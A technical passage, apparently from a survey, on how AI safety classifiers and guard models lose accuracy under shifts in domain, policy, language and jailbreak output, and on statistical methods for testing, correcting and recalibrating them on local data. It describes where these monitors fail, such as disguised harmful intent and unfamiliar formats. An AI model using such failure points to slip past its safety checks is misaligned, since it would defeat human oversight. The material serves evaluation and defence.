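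The new prompts are also harder by design. Many hide a harmful aim behind a professional purpose, and the error rate on those framed as business requests was 97%. Some may not be harmful. One of Young's examples asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which seems a reasonable question from anyone who works in security. The annotators agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89), but a guard model trained on a different policy could label such a prompt safe and be correct under that policy.

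The 57-point drop probably comes from a mix of unfamiliar wording, greater difficulty and a stricter idea of harm, perhaps with some contamination. Separating these causes would require new prompts as direct as the public ones. With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, which is small compared with the drop. The bigger weakness is that one person chose the attack styles, expecting them to work.

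### New domains and new rules

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built the *POLY-GUARD* benchmark (usually written PolyGuard) to compare the accuracy of guard models in specific fields, such as finance and education. They collected more than 150 policy documents from eight domains and extracted over 1,000 rules. They then used language models with weak safety training to write examples that break each rule, along with safe examples on the same topics. The benchmark has more than 100,000 items, split about evenly between safe and unsafe.

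They tested 19 guard models. These are F1 scores, out of 100, for four of them:

| Guard model | Finance | Education | Cybersecurity | Code generation | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 90.4 | 80.0 | 85.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| WildGuard | 86.5 | 69.4 | 80.2 | 55.0 | 56.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 58.5 | 33.5 | 83.5 | 39.0 | 5.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 46.9 | 46.0 | 51.8 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

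An evaluator's score in one domain is a poor guide to its score in another. Llama Guard 4 performs well on cybersecurity but is almost useless on the EU AI Act. Scores vary much less within a domain. WildGuard, for example, scored 76.0, 74.3 and 76.0 on three kinds of social media. If that pattern holds, an evaluator tested on one messaging service will probably do about as well on another.

Consistency isn't always a good sign, however. Llama Guard 3 1B has nearly the same F1 in every domain, with recall always close to 50%. Flagging half the items at random would produce the same results on a balanced test. Kang and colleagues cite this model's higher average F1 (48.5, against 42.3 for the 8-billion-parameter version) as evidence that smaller guard models can match larger ones, but the evidence is weak because flagging every item would score 66.7.

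No guard model's accuracy was measured in a home domain, so these differences between domains aren't strictly losses. They also combine input shift with policy shift. A model trained on a general list of hazards can't be expected to recognise practices that only the EU AI Act forbids, and more varied training text would not teach it to. The items are synthetic, so real bank customers may write quite differently, and each item's label follows from the rule used to generate it.

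A new version of a classifier can be more accurate on some categories and less accurate on others. On rules for Instagram, average F1 rose from 0.294 for the first Llama Guard to 0.605 for the fourth, mostly because of better coverage of categories such as misinformation. On hate speech, the fourth version scored lower than the third (0.734 against 0.777). An owner who cares mainly about one category could therefore lose accuracy by upgrading to a model that is better on average.

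### A classifier trained on one kind of text

The guard models in these comparisons had broad training data. A classifier with narrow training data can fail more completely, as one competition showed. In PAN's *Reasoning Trajectory Detection 2026* (2026), teams labelled reasoning traces, the intermediate text that some language models write before they answer, as safe or unsafe. According to the *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), the user requests behind the traces were openly harmful requests, jailbreaks, or harmless requests containing risky words. The teams trained on released data and submitted predictions for a test set whose labels they couldn't see.

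One entrant, Condrey (2026, *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*), fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe traces, was 0.834 in validation and 0.448 on the test set. On this test set, labelling traces by coin toss would score about 0.50, and labelling every trace unsafe would score 0.35.

The test traces differed from the training traces in almost every way.

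| | Training traces | Test traces |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length | 8,000–12,000 characters | 424 characters |
| Typical number of steps | 40–56 | 4–5 |
| Languages | One | More than 15 |
| Unsafe or potentially unsafe | 15% | 55% |

Condrey's other models dropped too. A logistic regression on word frequencies fell from 0.793 to 0.500. A model built on 28 hand-designed features ended at 0.362 and a simple rule based on refusals at 0.350, both about the same as labelling everything unsafe. The two models with the highest validation scores were also the two best on the test, though in reverse order, so validation roughly indicated which models were better but not how far they would all fall. Condrey argues that ordinary validation favours features specific to the training data, which fits the shortcuts that Fomin found in pooled safety datasets. But Condrey developed this explanation after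 seeing the results, and the evidence that a feature can disappear completely comes from the competition's other task, distinguishing human solutions from AI-generated ones.

These results all come from one participant, Condrey, and nobody has separated the effects of length, language and label balance. Other systems also failed. Two other teams used XLM-RoBERTa and scored 0.56 and 0.44, and the organisers' baseline, a fine-tuned RoBERTa encoder, scored 0.57.

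One team that trained on the competition data did better, scoring 0.65 with a LoRA adapter on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model. The winning system, which scored 0.75, combined two existing guard models, Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard. Condrey's final system scored 0.66 while avoiding the content of the traces almost entirely. It used a large language model to judge whether the user's request was harmful, searched the trace for refusals in 22 languages, and added further verdicts from language models. These systems differ in size, training and design, so their higher scores can't be attributed to any single choice.

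### Responses to attacks

Red-teaming combines several of these shifts. Attacks can distort a model's output, and every model has its own way of refusing or half-complying. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges under these conditions, using 100 requests from HarmBench, four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and five attacks, one of which was simply asking repeatedly. People scored 6,642 responses from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted a score of 3 or more as harmful.

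The four judges were Llama Guard 3, the HarmBench classifier, Nvidia's Aegis Guard and a judge called JailJudge. To measure their accuracy, the researchers selected 2,746 responses so that half were harmful for each pairing of attack and model, which means guessing would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on responses to direct requests ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for Gemma 27B. The paper gives the average over all judges as 57% in its text but 53% in a caption. Accuracy also varied with the category of harm. A new threshold wouldn't have helped much, because JailJudge's AUC on Llama's responses was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack.

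Those alarming figures come from an unusual set of responses. Most attacks fail, and paying people to label thousands of obvious refusals would have used up the budget, so the researchers ran every response through a different classifier, StrongREJECT, and sent only the ones it flagged to human labellers. Of these, 1,437 were harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper's dataset section swaps the percentages, giving the harmful share as 78% when it is 22%.

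So one classifier had already wrongly flagged every harmless response in the test. A hypothetical example shows how much this can lower a second judge's measured accuracy. Suppose there are 10,000 responses, 500 of them harmful, and the first classifier wrongly flags 950 of the 9,500 harmless ones. The second judge catches 90% of harmful responses, whether or not the first classifier flagged them. It wrongly flags half of those 950 harmless responses, but only 1% of the other harmless ones. The second judge's balanced accuracy is 92% over all 10,000 responses, but 70% on a balanced sample of those the first classifier flagged.

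The example assumes that judges tend to make the same mistakes, and the study has evidence that they do. On responses that every other judge got wrong, judges with an overall accuracy of 51% to 59% were right only 17% to 30% of the time. For some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so voting would not correct those errors.

Errors by the human labellers can't explain much of the result. Contractors supplied about two thirds of the labels, and the researchers agreed with 95% of the contractors' decisions in a check of 90 assignments. If 5% of all the labels were wrong at random, a perfect judge would still score about 90% on the balanced set. The labelling scale could matter more. It runs from refusal to compliance and has no level for the garbled or irrelevant text that attacks often produce. The most common score was 1, which is defined as an explicit refusal.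 It would be odd for StrongREJECT to misclassify so many plain refusals, so the labellers may also have used that score for nonsense.

The result is therefore more relevant to reported attack success rates, which count the responses that a judge has flagged. It doesn't mean that these judges are at chance on ordinary traffic, or even on all red-teaming output. In this sample, a red team that relied on StrongREJECT's verdicts would have been wrong nearly four times out of five. The error grows with the number of attempts. One of the attacks generates up to 10,000 responses per request, so a judge with a false positive rate of 0.1% could report about ten successes even if the model never complied. In the paper's main example, this attack had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

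### Where accuracy holds up

HarmBench requests are easy to recognise when the evaluator sees the request itself rather than a model's response. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 guard models in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*. The five with the highest overall recall each caught 99% or 100% of 103 HarmBench requests, but only 62% to 80% of the toxic items in RealToxicityPrompts, a large collection of naturally occurring text. Most HarmBench requests state their harmful aim openly, while toxicity in ordinary writing can be mild or implied.

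Explicitness seems to matter within a single model as well. Llama Guard missed 19% of unsafe items in the categories Harsh and colleagues call explicit and 83% in the implicit ones. Their comparison has weaknesses. The guard models may have trained on HarmBench, which has been public since 2024, and the toxicity labels come from an automatic scorer with a cutoff of 0.5. Raising that cutoff to 0.7 removed the milder items from the unsafe class and increased the best model's recall over the whole benchmark from 84% to 92%, so some of the apparent misses were probably borderline items.

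Accuracy also tends to hold up when the new data resemble the old. *MKJ at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026) compares development and test scores for detecting polarising text, a task that uses similar classifiers but is not a safety task. Across 15 languages, the change from development to test ranged from a gain of 4.1 points to a loss of 8.5, with a median close to zero. By contrast, Condrey's XLM-RoBERTa lost 39 points when language, length and label balance changed together.

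A threshold that keeps violations well below a limit on its original data can still meet that limit after some shift. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for AI-written medical summaries, sets thresholds meant to keep the rate of violations for omitted information at or below 15%. When its developers moved thresholds from one dataset to another, the rate stayed within the limit in 19 of 20 cases and reached 15.5% in the other. The rates had been well below the limit on the original data. This caution made the transferred thresholds inefficient, and the developers still recommend recalibrating for each new domain.

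*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) reports that harmfulness detectors based on how a probe's score changes during a model's reasoning also transfer between safety datasets. The level at which the score settles matters most, so such a detector might depend less on the wording of any one step.

The evaluators that transferred well were generally tested on openly harmful text, a familiar kind of writing or a modest change of style, or they started with a wide safety margin. The large losses in accuracy came from disguised intent, unfamiliar languages and lengths, rules the evaluator had never learned, and samples made up of another classifier's mistakes. No study varied these factors one at a time across the same evaluators, so how much each contributes is unknown.

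| Study | Kind of shift | Before | After | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiras and colleagues, HarmBench classifier | Style only | Misses 12% of unsafe responses | Misses 36% | Only 50 unsafe responses |
| Young, Qwen3Guard 8B | New prompts with disguised intent | 91.0% accuracy | 33.8% | 145 prompts, harder by design and some of them debatable |
| Young, Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | Same | 56.2% accuracy | 49.7% | Poor on both sets, with many outputs apparently unreadable |
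| Kang and colleagues, WildGuard | Domain and policy | F1 of 86.5 in finance | 55.0 in code generation | Synthetic items and no home domain |
| Condrey, XLM-RoBERTa | Length, language and label balance | Macro-F1 of 0.834 | 0.448 | One participant, with all the shifts at once |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety*, HarmBench classifier | Attacks and evaluated models | No matching measurement | 45% to 58% accuracy on direct requests to two models | Only responses that another classifier had flagged |
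| Harsh and colleagues, top five models | Explicit requests to natural text | 99–100% recall | 62–80% | Automatic toxicity labels |
| *CARE* | Medical dataset | Limit of 15% violations | Within the limit in 19 of 20 transfers | Wide margin, at a cost in efficiency |

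## Testing an evaluator on local data

The published losses vary too much to predict how an evaluator will perform on an owner's traffic. Owners have to measure that themselves, preferably before the evaluator makes any real decisions. The basic test is to run the evaluator on a sample of local items and compare its flags with human labels. Most of the difficulty is in getting reliable labels and finding enough unsafe items.

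### Labels worth testing against

Labelling starts with a written definition of the metric. "Improper financial advice" is too vague for a bank, because labellers will disagree about whether it includes naming a fund or explaining how a share option works. The owner should decide such cases in advance and write down the decisions with examples. The items to be labelled should come from real traffic and include everything the evaluator will see, such as earlier turns of the conversation.

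At least two people should label each item, without seeing the evaluator's score or each other's answers. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, a study of toxic comments on social media, Wu and Resnick (2024) had five crowdworkers label each comment and took the majority vote. The workers first had to read the definitions, practise on five comments and answer four test questions correctly.

Raw agreement between labellers is misleading when harm is rare. Suppose two people label 1,000 items and each marks 20 as unsafe, but only 10 of those are the same items. They agree on 98% of all items, yet chance alone would produce 96.08% agreement (0.98² + 0.02²). Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

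$$\kappa = \frac{0.98 - 0.9608}{1 - 0.9608} \approx 0.49$$

A kappa this low often means the definition is ambiguous. The labellers should then discuss the disputed items, revise the definition and label again.

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) propose keeping an automated judge if it agrees with experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. They have not yet made this comparison for their own system, a coach for dental hygiene students.

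### Keeping the test set separate

The owner may later want labelled items to set a threshold or re-tune the head, so it is best to reserve the test items first and keep them out of both tasks.

A random split doesn't keep training and test data separate enough, because traffic contains many near-copies. One customer's software may send the same template thousands of times with only a name changed, and each turn of a conversation may repeat the earlier ones. If copies land on both sides of the split, a re-tuned head can score well by memorising them. Each conversation, and preferably all of a customer's traffic, should therefore stay on one side. Training on older items and testing on newer ones also shows how well the head handles texts that arrive after its training. Fomin applied the same idea on a larger scale by holding out datasets.

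### How many unsafe items a test needs

If an evaluator catches 85 of 100 unsafe test items, its measured recall is 85%, but a different 100 items would give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true value. With a measured proportion $\hat p$ from $n$ items, and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

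If an evaluator catches 85 of 100 harmful items, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 77% to 91%, so an owner who requires 80% recall can't be sure the evaluator meets that. The interval is 64% to 95% for 17 out of 20, and 81% to 88% for 340 out of 400. These intervals assume the items are independent, so if most of the 100 came from three persistent users, the real uncertainty is larger.

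When 2% of traffic is unsafe, a uniform random sample needs about 5,000 items to include 100 unsafe ones, and 20,000 to include 400. Having two people label each item doubles the labelling work.

### Sampling by score band

Labeling only the items an evaluator flags measures its precision but can't reveal what it misses. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, ran a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million news comments, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter's accuracy was nearly 95% and its precision 58%, but it flagged only 33% of the toxic comments, and a review of flagged comments alone would not have found the rest.

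A more efficient approach is to divide the traffic into bands by score, label a random sample from each band, and weight the results by the size of the band. Here is an invented example with 100,000 items, 1,000 labels and a threshold of 0.5:

| Score | Items in traffic | Labelled | Unsafe among labelled | Estimated unsafe in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 90,000 | 600 | 3 | 450 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 7,000 | 200 | 10 | 350 |
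| 0.5 to 0.9 | 2,000 | 100 | 15 | 300 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 900 |

Each labelled item in the lowest band represents 150 items, and each one in the highest band represents 10. The estimated total is 2,000 unsafe items, of which the evaluator flags 1,200, so recall is 60%. Counting the labelled items without weights, a mistake Wu and Resnick warn against, would give 105 out of 118, or 89%, because the sample heavily over-represents high-scoring items. Leaving out the lowest band would also overstate recall, at 77%.

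The recall estimate depends heavily on the three unsafe items found in the lowest band. The Wilson interval for 3 out of 600 implies between about 150 and 1,300 unsafe items in that band, so recall could be anywhere from 42% to 70% even if the counts for the other bands are exactly right. Most of the labels should therefore go to the lowest band. Still, the 1,000 labels estimate the total number of unsafe items as precisely as about 2,300 labels from a uniform sample would.

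Wei and colleagues found a similar reduction in labelling, of up to half, in simulations on the news comments. They recommend using bands with equal numbers of items and labelling a small pilot sample from each to decide how to divide the remaining labels among the bands. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a larger gain for a Reserve Bank of Australia classifier that finds paragraphs about wages. Labelling 60 paragraphs from each of ten bands cut the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014. But low-scoring paragraphs in that data were very rarely about wages, so there were few misses to find.

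*Agile Modeling* (2023), which tests image classifiers, samples by band but leaves out the weights because the lowest band's would be extremely large. Leaving them out is reasonable for comparing classifiers on the same images, but the results don't measure recall on real traffic.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest gives each item its own chance of selection instead of using bands. The chance rises with the item's views and risk score, and a small added constant means low-scoring items can still be chosen. Dividing by the chance of selection then corrects for the uneven sampling. Compared with sampling by views alone, this method raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. Putting too much weight on the score can make the estimate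 less precise. In a simulation, weighting by the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but weighting by its fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score did.

### Correcting a flag rate for known errors

Owners often want to know what share of their traffic is unsafe. The share that the evaluator flags is a poor answer, because it includes false alarms and omits misses. If recall and specificity (the share of safe items left alone) are known, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978 corrects for both:

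$$\text{unsafe share} = \frac{\text{flag rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If an evaluator with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 6.7% of items, the estimated share of unsafe items is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017/0.85, or 2%. At that share, the evaluator would flag 90% of the 2% that are unsafe and 5% of the 98% that are safe, which adds up to 6.7% of all items.

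At low base rates, the corrected estimate of the unsafe share is very sensitive to specificity. If the true specificity were 0.94, the same flag rate would give an estimate of 0.8%, and at 0.96 it would give 3.1%. Lowering recall from 0.90 to 0.80 only moves the estimate from 2% to 2.3%. If the owner had measured specificity on 200 safe items and found 190 correct, the Wilson interval would run from 91% to 97%, and the corrected share could be anything from zero to more than 4%. A test set built mainly to measure recall, with many unsafe items and few safe ones, is badly suited to this correction. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction only when the false positive rate exceeds roughly a tenth of the measured rate, and otherwise report the uncorrected figure.

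Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when the correction is more precise than having people label a random sample. By their condition, with plenty of labels and with recall and specificity both at 95%, the correction is more precise only if between about 6% and 94% of items are unsafe. For rarer harms, the owner would do better to use the same number of labels on a random sample and count the unsafe items directly.

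With this correction, the owner can measure the error rates once and reuse them. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the base rate changes, provided recall and specificity stay the same. But a new domain often changes both, and even a new writing style can, as Eiras and colleagues found when they rewrote responses as stories.

Borrowed error rates can make an estimate worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the uncorrected grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' grades with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. The correction formula's denominator, recall plus specificity minus 1, was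 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Dividing by a number close to zero magnifies any error, so Fiedler recommends reporting the denominator for each model, with a confidence interval, beside any corrected result.

An alternative method assumes that an item with a given score has the same chance of being unsafe in the new domain as in the old, instead of assuming fixed error rates. Wu and Resnick compared the two approaches in simulations where they knew the true share of unsafe items. Each was accurate when its own assumption held. Under the wrong assumption and with a weak classifier, the method based on fixed score distributions for each class estimated 98% when the true share was 33%, and the alternative estimated 24% when it was 60%. A strong classifier kept the errors to about 7 points. On real comments from 2022, switching assumptions changed which of Reddit and Twitter/X seemed more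 toxic late in the year, and it mattered far more than sampling error. Labelling a fresh sample from the new domain is the safest way to find out which assumption holds there, if either does.

### Combining evaluator scores with fresh labels

Once an owner has fresh labels, prediction-powered inference can combine them with the evaluator's output on a much larger set. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, and it requires no assumptions about how good the evaluator is. The estimate is the evaluator's average on $N$ unlabelled items plus its average error on $n$ labelled ones:

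$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$$

Here $f$ is the evaluator's output, in this case 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise, and $y$ is the human label. Suppose the evaluator flags 6.7% of 100,000 unlabelled items. People label another 1,000 chosen at random and find 24 unsafe. The evaluator flags 22 of those 24 and 49 of the safe items, or 71 in total. The estimated unsafe rate is 6.7% + (2.4% − 7.1%) = 2.0%. The labelled sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of flagged items than the traffic as a whole, so the method adjusts the human figure of 2.4% downwards.

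For this evaluator the adjustment is too strong. False alarms outnumber real catches, and subtracting them adds more noise than the large sample removes. *PPI++* (2023) solves this with a weight $\lambda$ on the evaluator's contribution:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} y_j + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j\right)$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ uses only the human labels, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the original method. The best value here is about 0.3. These are the results of each method on the invented data, with approximate 95% margins:

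| Method | Estimated unsafe share | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate, uncorrected | 6.7% | ±0.15 |
| Error-rate correction | 1.9% | ±1.58 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.0% | ±1.38 |
| Human labels alone | 2.4% | ±0.95 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 2.3% | ±0.81 |

The estimate with the narrowest margin of error is also the most wrong, because a huge sample does not reduce bias. Compared with using human labels alone, the tuned method is equivalent to adding about 360 labels, a useful but modest gain. A more accurate evaluator would save more labels. The ranking of the two corrections agrees with a proof by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance when the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same population.

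Prediction-powered inference needs labels drawn at random from the traffic in question, or labels from a score-band sample with the band weights applied to both the labels and the flags. Suppose the owner instead reused labels from a benchmark that is half unsafe, on which the evaluator had the same recall of 0.90 and specificity of 0.95. The evaluator would flag 47.5% of the benchmark, which is 2.5 points too low. The untuned method would add those 2.5 points to the local flag rate and report 9.2% unsafe, while the error-rate correction would still give 2%.

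## Choosing between a new threshold, a new prompt and retraining

A local test gives the owner a score and a human label for each item, which is usually enough to show which repair the evaluator needs. The easiest repair is a new threshold, which changes only one number. Recalibration changes one or two numbers. A new prompt takes little effort to write, but it works only if the evaluator follows written instructions. Retraining takes the most work because it requires more labels and produces a new evaluator that needs its own tests.

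The choice depends mainly on whether the evaluator still ranks unsafe items above safe ones. ROC-AUC measures this, but small samples make it noisy. With 100 unsafe and 900 safe items, an AUC of 0.95 has a margin of error of about 0.03, so a drop to 0.93 may be due to chance. AUC also averages over thresholds that no owner would use. A more useful test is whether any threshold gives enough recall at a tolerable false positive rate. If one does, the owner doesn't need to retrain.

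### Moving the threshold

A new threshold is enough when the ranking is intact but the error rates have changed, as when every logit falls by the same amount. Owners with a fixed limit on false alarms can set the threshold from safe items alone. They score $m$ safe local items and choose the threshold that a share $q$ of them exceeds. By a bound in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), the true false positive rate is then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

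$$q + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

For a target of 1%, 1,000 safe items and 95% confidence, the bound is 5.3%. It is loose because it holds for any distribution of scores. If no two items have the same score, an exact calculation gives a bound of about 1.7%.

The bound applies only to safe items like the ones in the sample. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold set on curated harmless prompts may give a very different false positive rate on real users' prompts. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which tests a threshold-setting method on emails, gives a limit on how far the false positive rate can exceed its target. The limit is $\varepsilon$, the total variation distance between the old and new safe items (the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event). With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a false positive rate with a 1% target could reach 6%.

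Items already confirmed as safe are a poor substitute for a random sample, because they may have been selected through automatic clearance or a customer's complaint. The owner should label a random sample of local traffic, then measure recall separately, because a limit on false alarms doesn't limit the number of unsafe items the evaluator misses.

### Correcting the probabilities

Some systems use the score for more than a yes-or-no flag. They may send uncertain items to a slower judge, or weigh the cost of a miss against the cost of a false alarm. If a miss costs $c_M$ and a false alarm costs $c_F$, flagging is the cheaper choice when the probability that the item is unsafe exceeds

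$$\frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}$$

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, this threshold is 0.05. The rule works only if the scores are calibrated probabilities.

Two standard corrections start from the logit $z$, which for an evaluator like Luna-2 is the difference between its two output logits. Temperature scaling divides the logit by a constant $T$, and Platt scaling multiplies it by $a$ and adds $b$:

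$$p_{\text{temperature}} = \sigma\left(\frac{z}{T}\right) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{Platt}} = \sigma(az + b)$$

The owner chooses the constants that make the human labels on a calibration set most probable. A temperature of 2 lowers a score of 0.95 to 0.81, which is appropriate if the evaluator was overconfident.

Neither correction changes the ranking or the AUC, provided $T$ and $a$ are positive, because a higher logit still gives a higher probability. Temperature scaling doesn't change any decision at a threshold of 0.5, so it can't repair logits that have all fallen by 1.5. Platt scaling can, with $b = 1.5$. At other thresholds, both corrections can change decisions. If the threshold was 0.9, the item that went from 0.95 to 0.81 is no longer flagged, so the owner has to reset the threshold after recalibrating.

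Calibration doesn't reorder items, so it doesn't help identify which of an evaluator's answers are doubtful. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found this with image classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low. Temperature scaling made their probabilities more accurate but did not improve the selection of images to abstain on.

Calibration fits only a few constants, so it should need few labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites a study in which as few as 50 labelled examples from the new domain recovered most of the lost calibration. But if 2% of items are unsafe, a random sample of 50 will contain only about one unsafe item. The owner would have to add extra unsafe items to the sample and then correct for their inflated share.

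### When only the base rate has changed

The correction for a changed base rate also adds a constant to the logit, but the owner can calculate the constant without fitting anything. If the share of unsafe items was $\pi$ in the training data and is $\pi'$ in local traffic, the corrected logit is

$$z' = z + \ln\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} - \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Suppose an evaluator trained on data that was half unsafe gives an item a score of 0.95, and 2% of local traffic is unsafe. The logit of 0.95 is 2.94. The log prior odds were 0 in training and are −3.89 now, so the corrected logit is −0.95 and the corrected score is about 0.28. The correction raises scores when unsafe content becomes more common. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, the unsafe share of social media posts rises from 20% to 35%, so a score of 0.50 should become 0.68.

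If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for corrected scores is 0.05, so the evaluator should still flag an item with a corrected score of 0.28. On the uncorrected scale, the right threshold has risen from 0.05 to 0.72.

The formula assumes that the scores were calibrated on the training data and that only the base rate has changed. The owner can check the second assumption in the local test. If it holds, recall and the false positive rate should match their original values, while precision and the flag rate differ. If recall has changed too, the formula will give wrong probabilities.

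### How well calibrated guard models are

Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks in October 2024. They measured expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by the model's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

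Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. A model that is 95% confident in every answer and right 80% of the time has an ECE of 15%.

Every guard model had an average ECE above 10%, a level that Liu and colleagues call poor. The averages ran from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard on prompts, and from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a HarmBench classifier on responses. Many of the models gave most of their answers with over 90% confidence. Calibration also depended on which model had written the responses. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on responses from Qwen and 39.4% on responses from Zephyr, although these subsets had only 62 and 33 responses.

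Liu and colleagues conclude that guard models tend to be overconfident, but one of their main examples doesn't support this. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. An F1 that high means at most 13.4% of its answers were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 13.4 points of the ECE. Either WildGuard was badly underconfident on many of the prompts it got right, or one of the figures is wrong.

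They then tried three corrections. One was temperature scaling. The other two need no labels. Contextual calibration measures how strongly a model favours "safe" when the input is blank and removes that preference. Batch calibration does the same with the model's average answer over a batch of real items. These are some of the average ECEs, in percent:

| Guard model | Task | Uncorrected | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
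|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Prompts | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Prompts | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 |
| WildGuard | Prompts | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Responses | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 | 23.7 |
| MD-Judge | Responses | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 | 14.6 |
| WildGuard | Responses | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 18.6 |

Temperature scaling improved eight of the nine models on responses, but by no more than 3.3 points. These gains probably understate what the method can do, because Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature only on the XSTest benchmark and then used it on all the others. Llama Guard's ECE fell from 20.5% to 9.4% on XSTest itself, but its average over the six other prompt benchmarks fell only from 29.8% to 29.1%. A temperature fitted on one kind of text doesn't seem to work well on another, so owners should fit it on their own data.

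Contextual calibration improved five of the six models on prompts but made seven of the nine worse on responses. Unlike temperature scaling, it can change a model's decisions at a threshold of 0.5. WildGuard gives a blank input a 99.5% chance of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199 for every prompt. WildGuard's ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench prompts, which are all unsafe, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on a benchmark that was 31% unsafe. Batch calibration made all six models worse on prompts, probably because it corrects for a high or low base rate as if it were a bias in the model.

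More recent guard models have similar problems. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Qwen3Guard was one of the most accurate classifiers tested, but its confidence scores were less reliable than those of the study's own model, which had an average ECE of 8.75%.

A low ECE doesn't make an evaluator useful. On traffic that is 2% unsafe, an evaluator that labels every item safe with 98% confidence has an ECE of zero but misses every unsafe item. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, therefore examines how confident detectors are when they miss attacks.

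### When the ranking has fallen or the policy has changed

If no threshold gives acceptable error rates, the evaluator needs retraining on local examples. Before retraining, the owner should check that the evaluator receives the whole text, because more training examples won't restore missing text. In one comparison of guard models, a decision model called Laya read at most 512 tokens at a time, which cut off part of the input in all 1,000 test items. Its accuracy was 54.4% on a balanced test.

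A policy change can lower AUC by changing the labels, which can be mistaken for a decline in the evaluator's ability to rank items. To check for this, the owner can label the same items under both the old policy and the new one. If the evaluator agrees with the old labels but not the new ones, the drop comes from the policy change rather than a failure to interpret the text, and the owner should relabel the affected examples before retraining. If the evaluator receives the policy at run time, rewriting the policy might make retraining unnecessary.

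### Evaluators that read the policy at run time

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models, used as judges, follow a policy they are given. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and three trained for safety classification. The main dataset had 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, and a second had 194 in English. Human labels recorded the category and severity of each prompt, so the researchers could work out the correct verdict under any policy.

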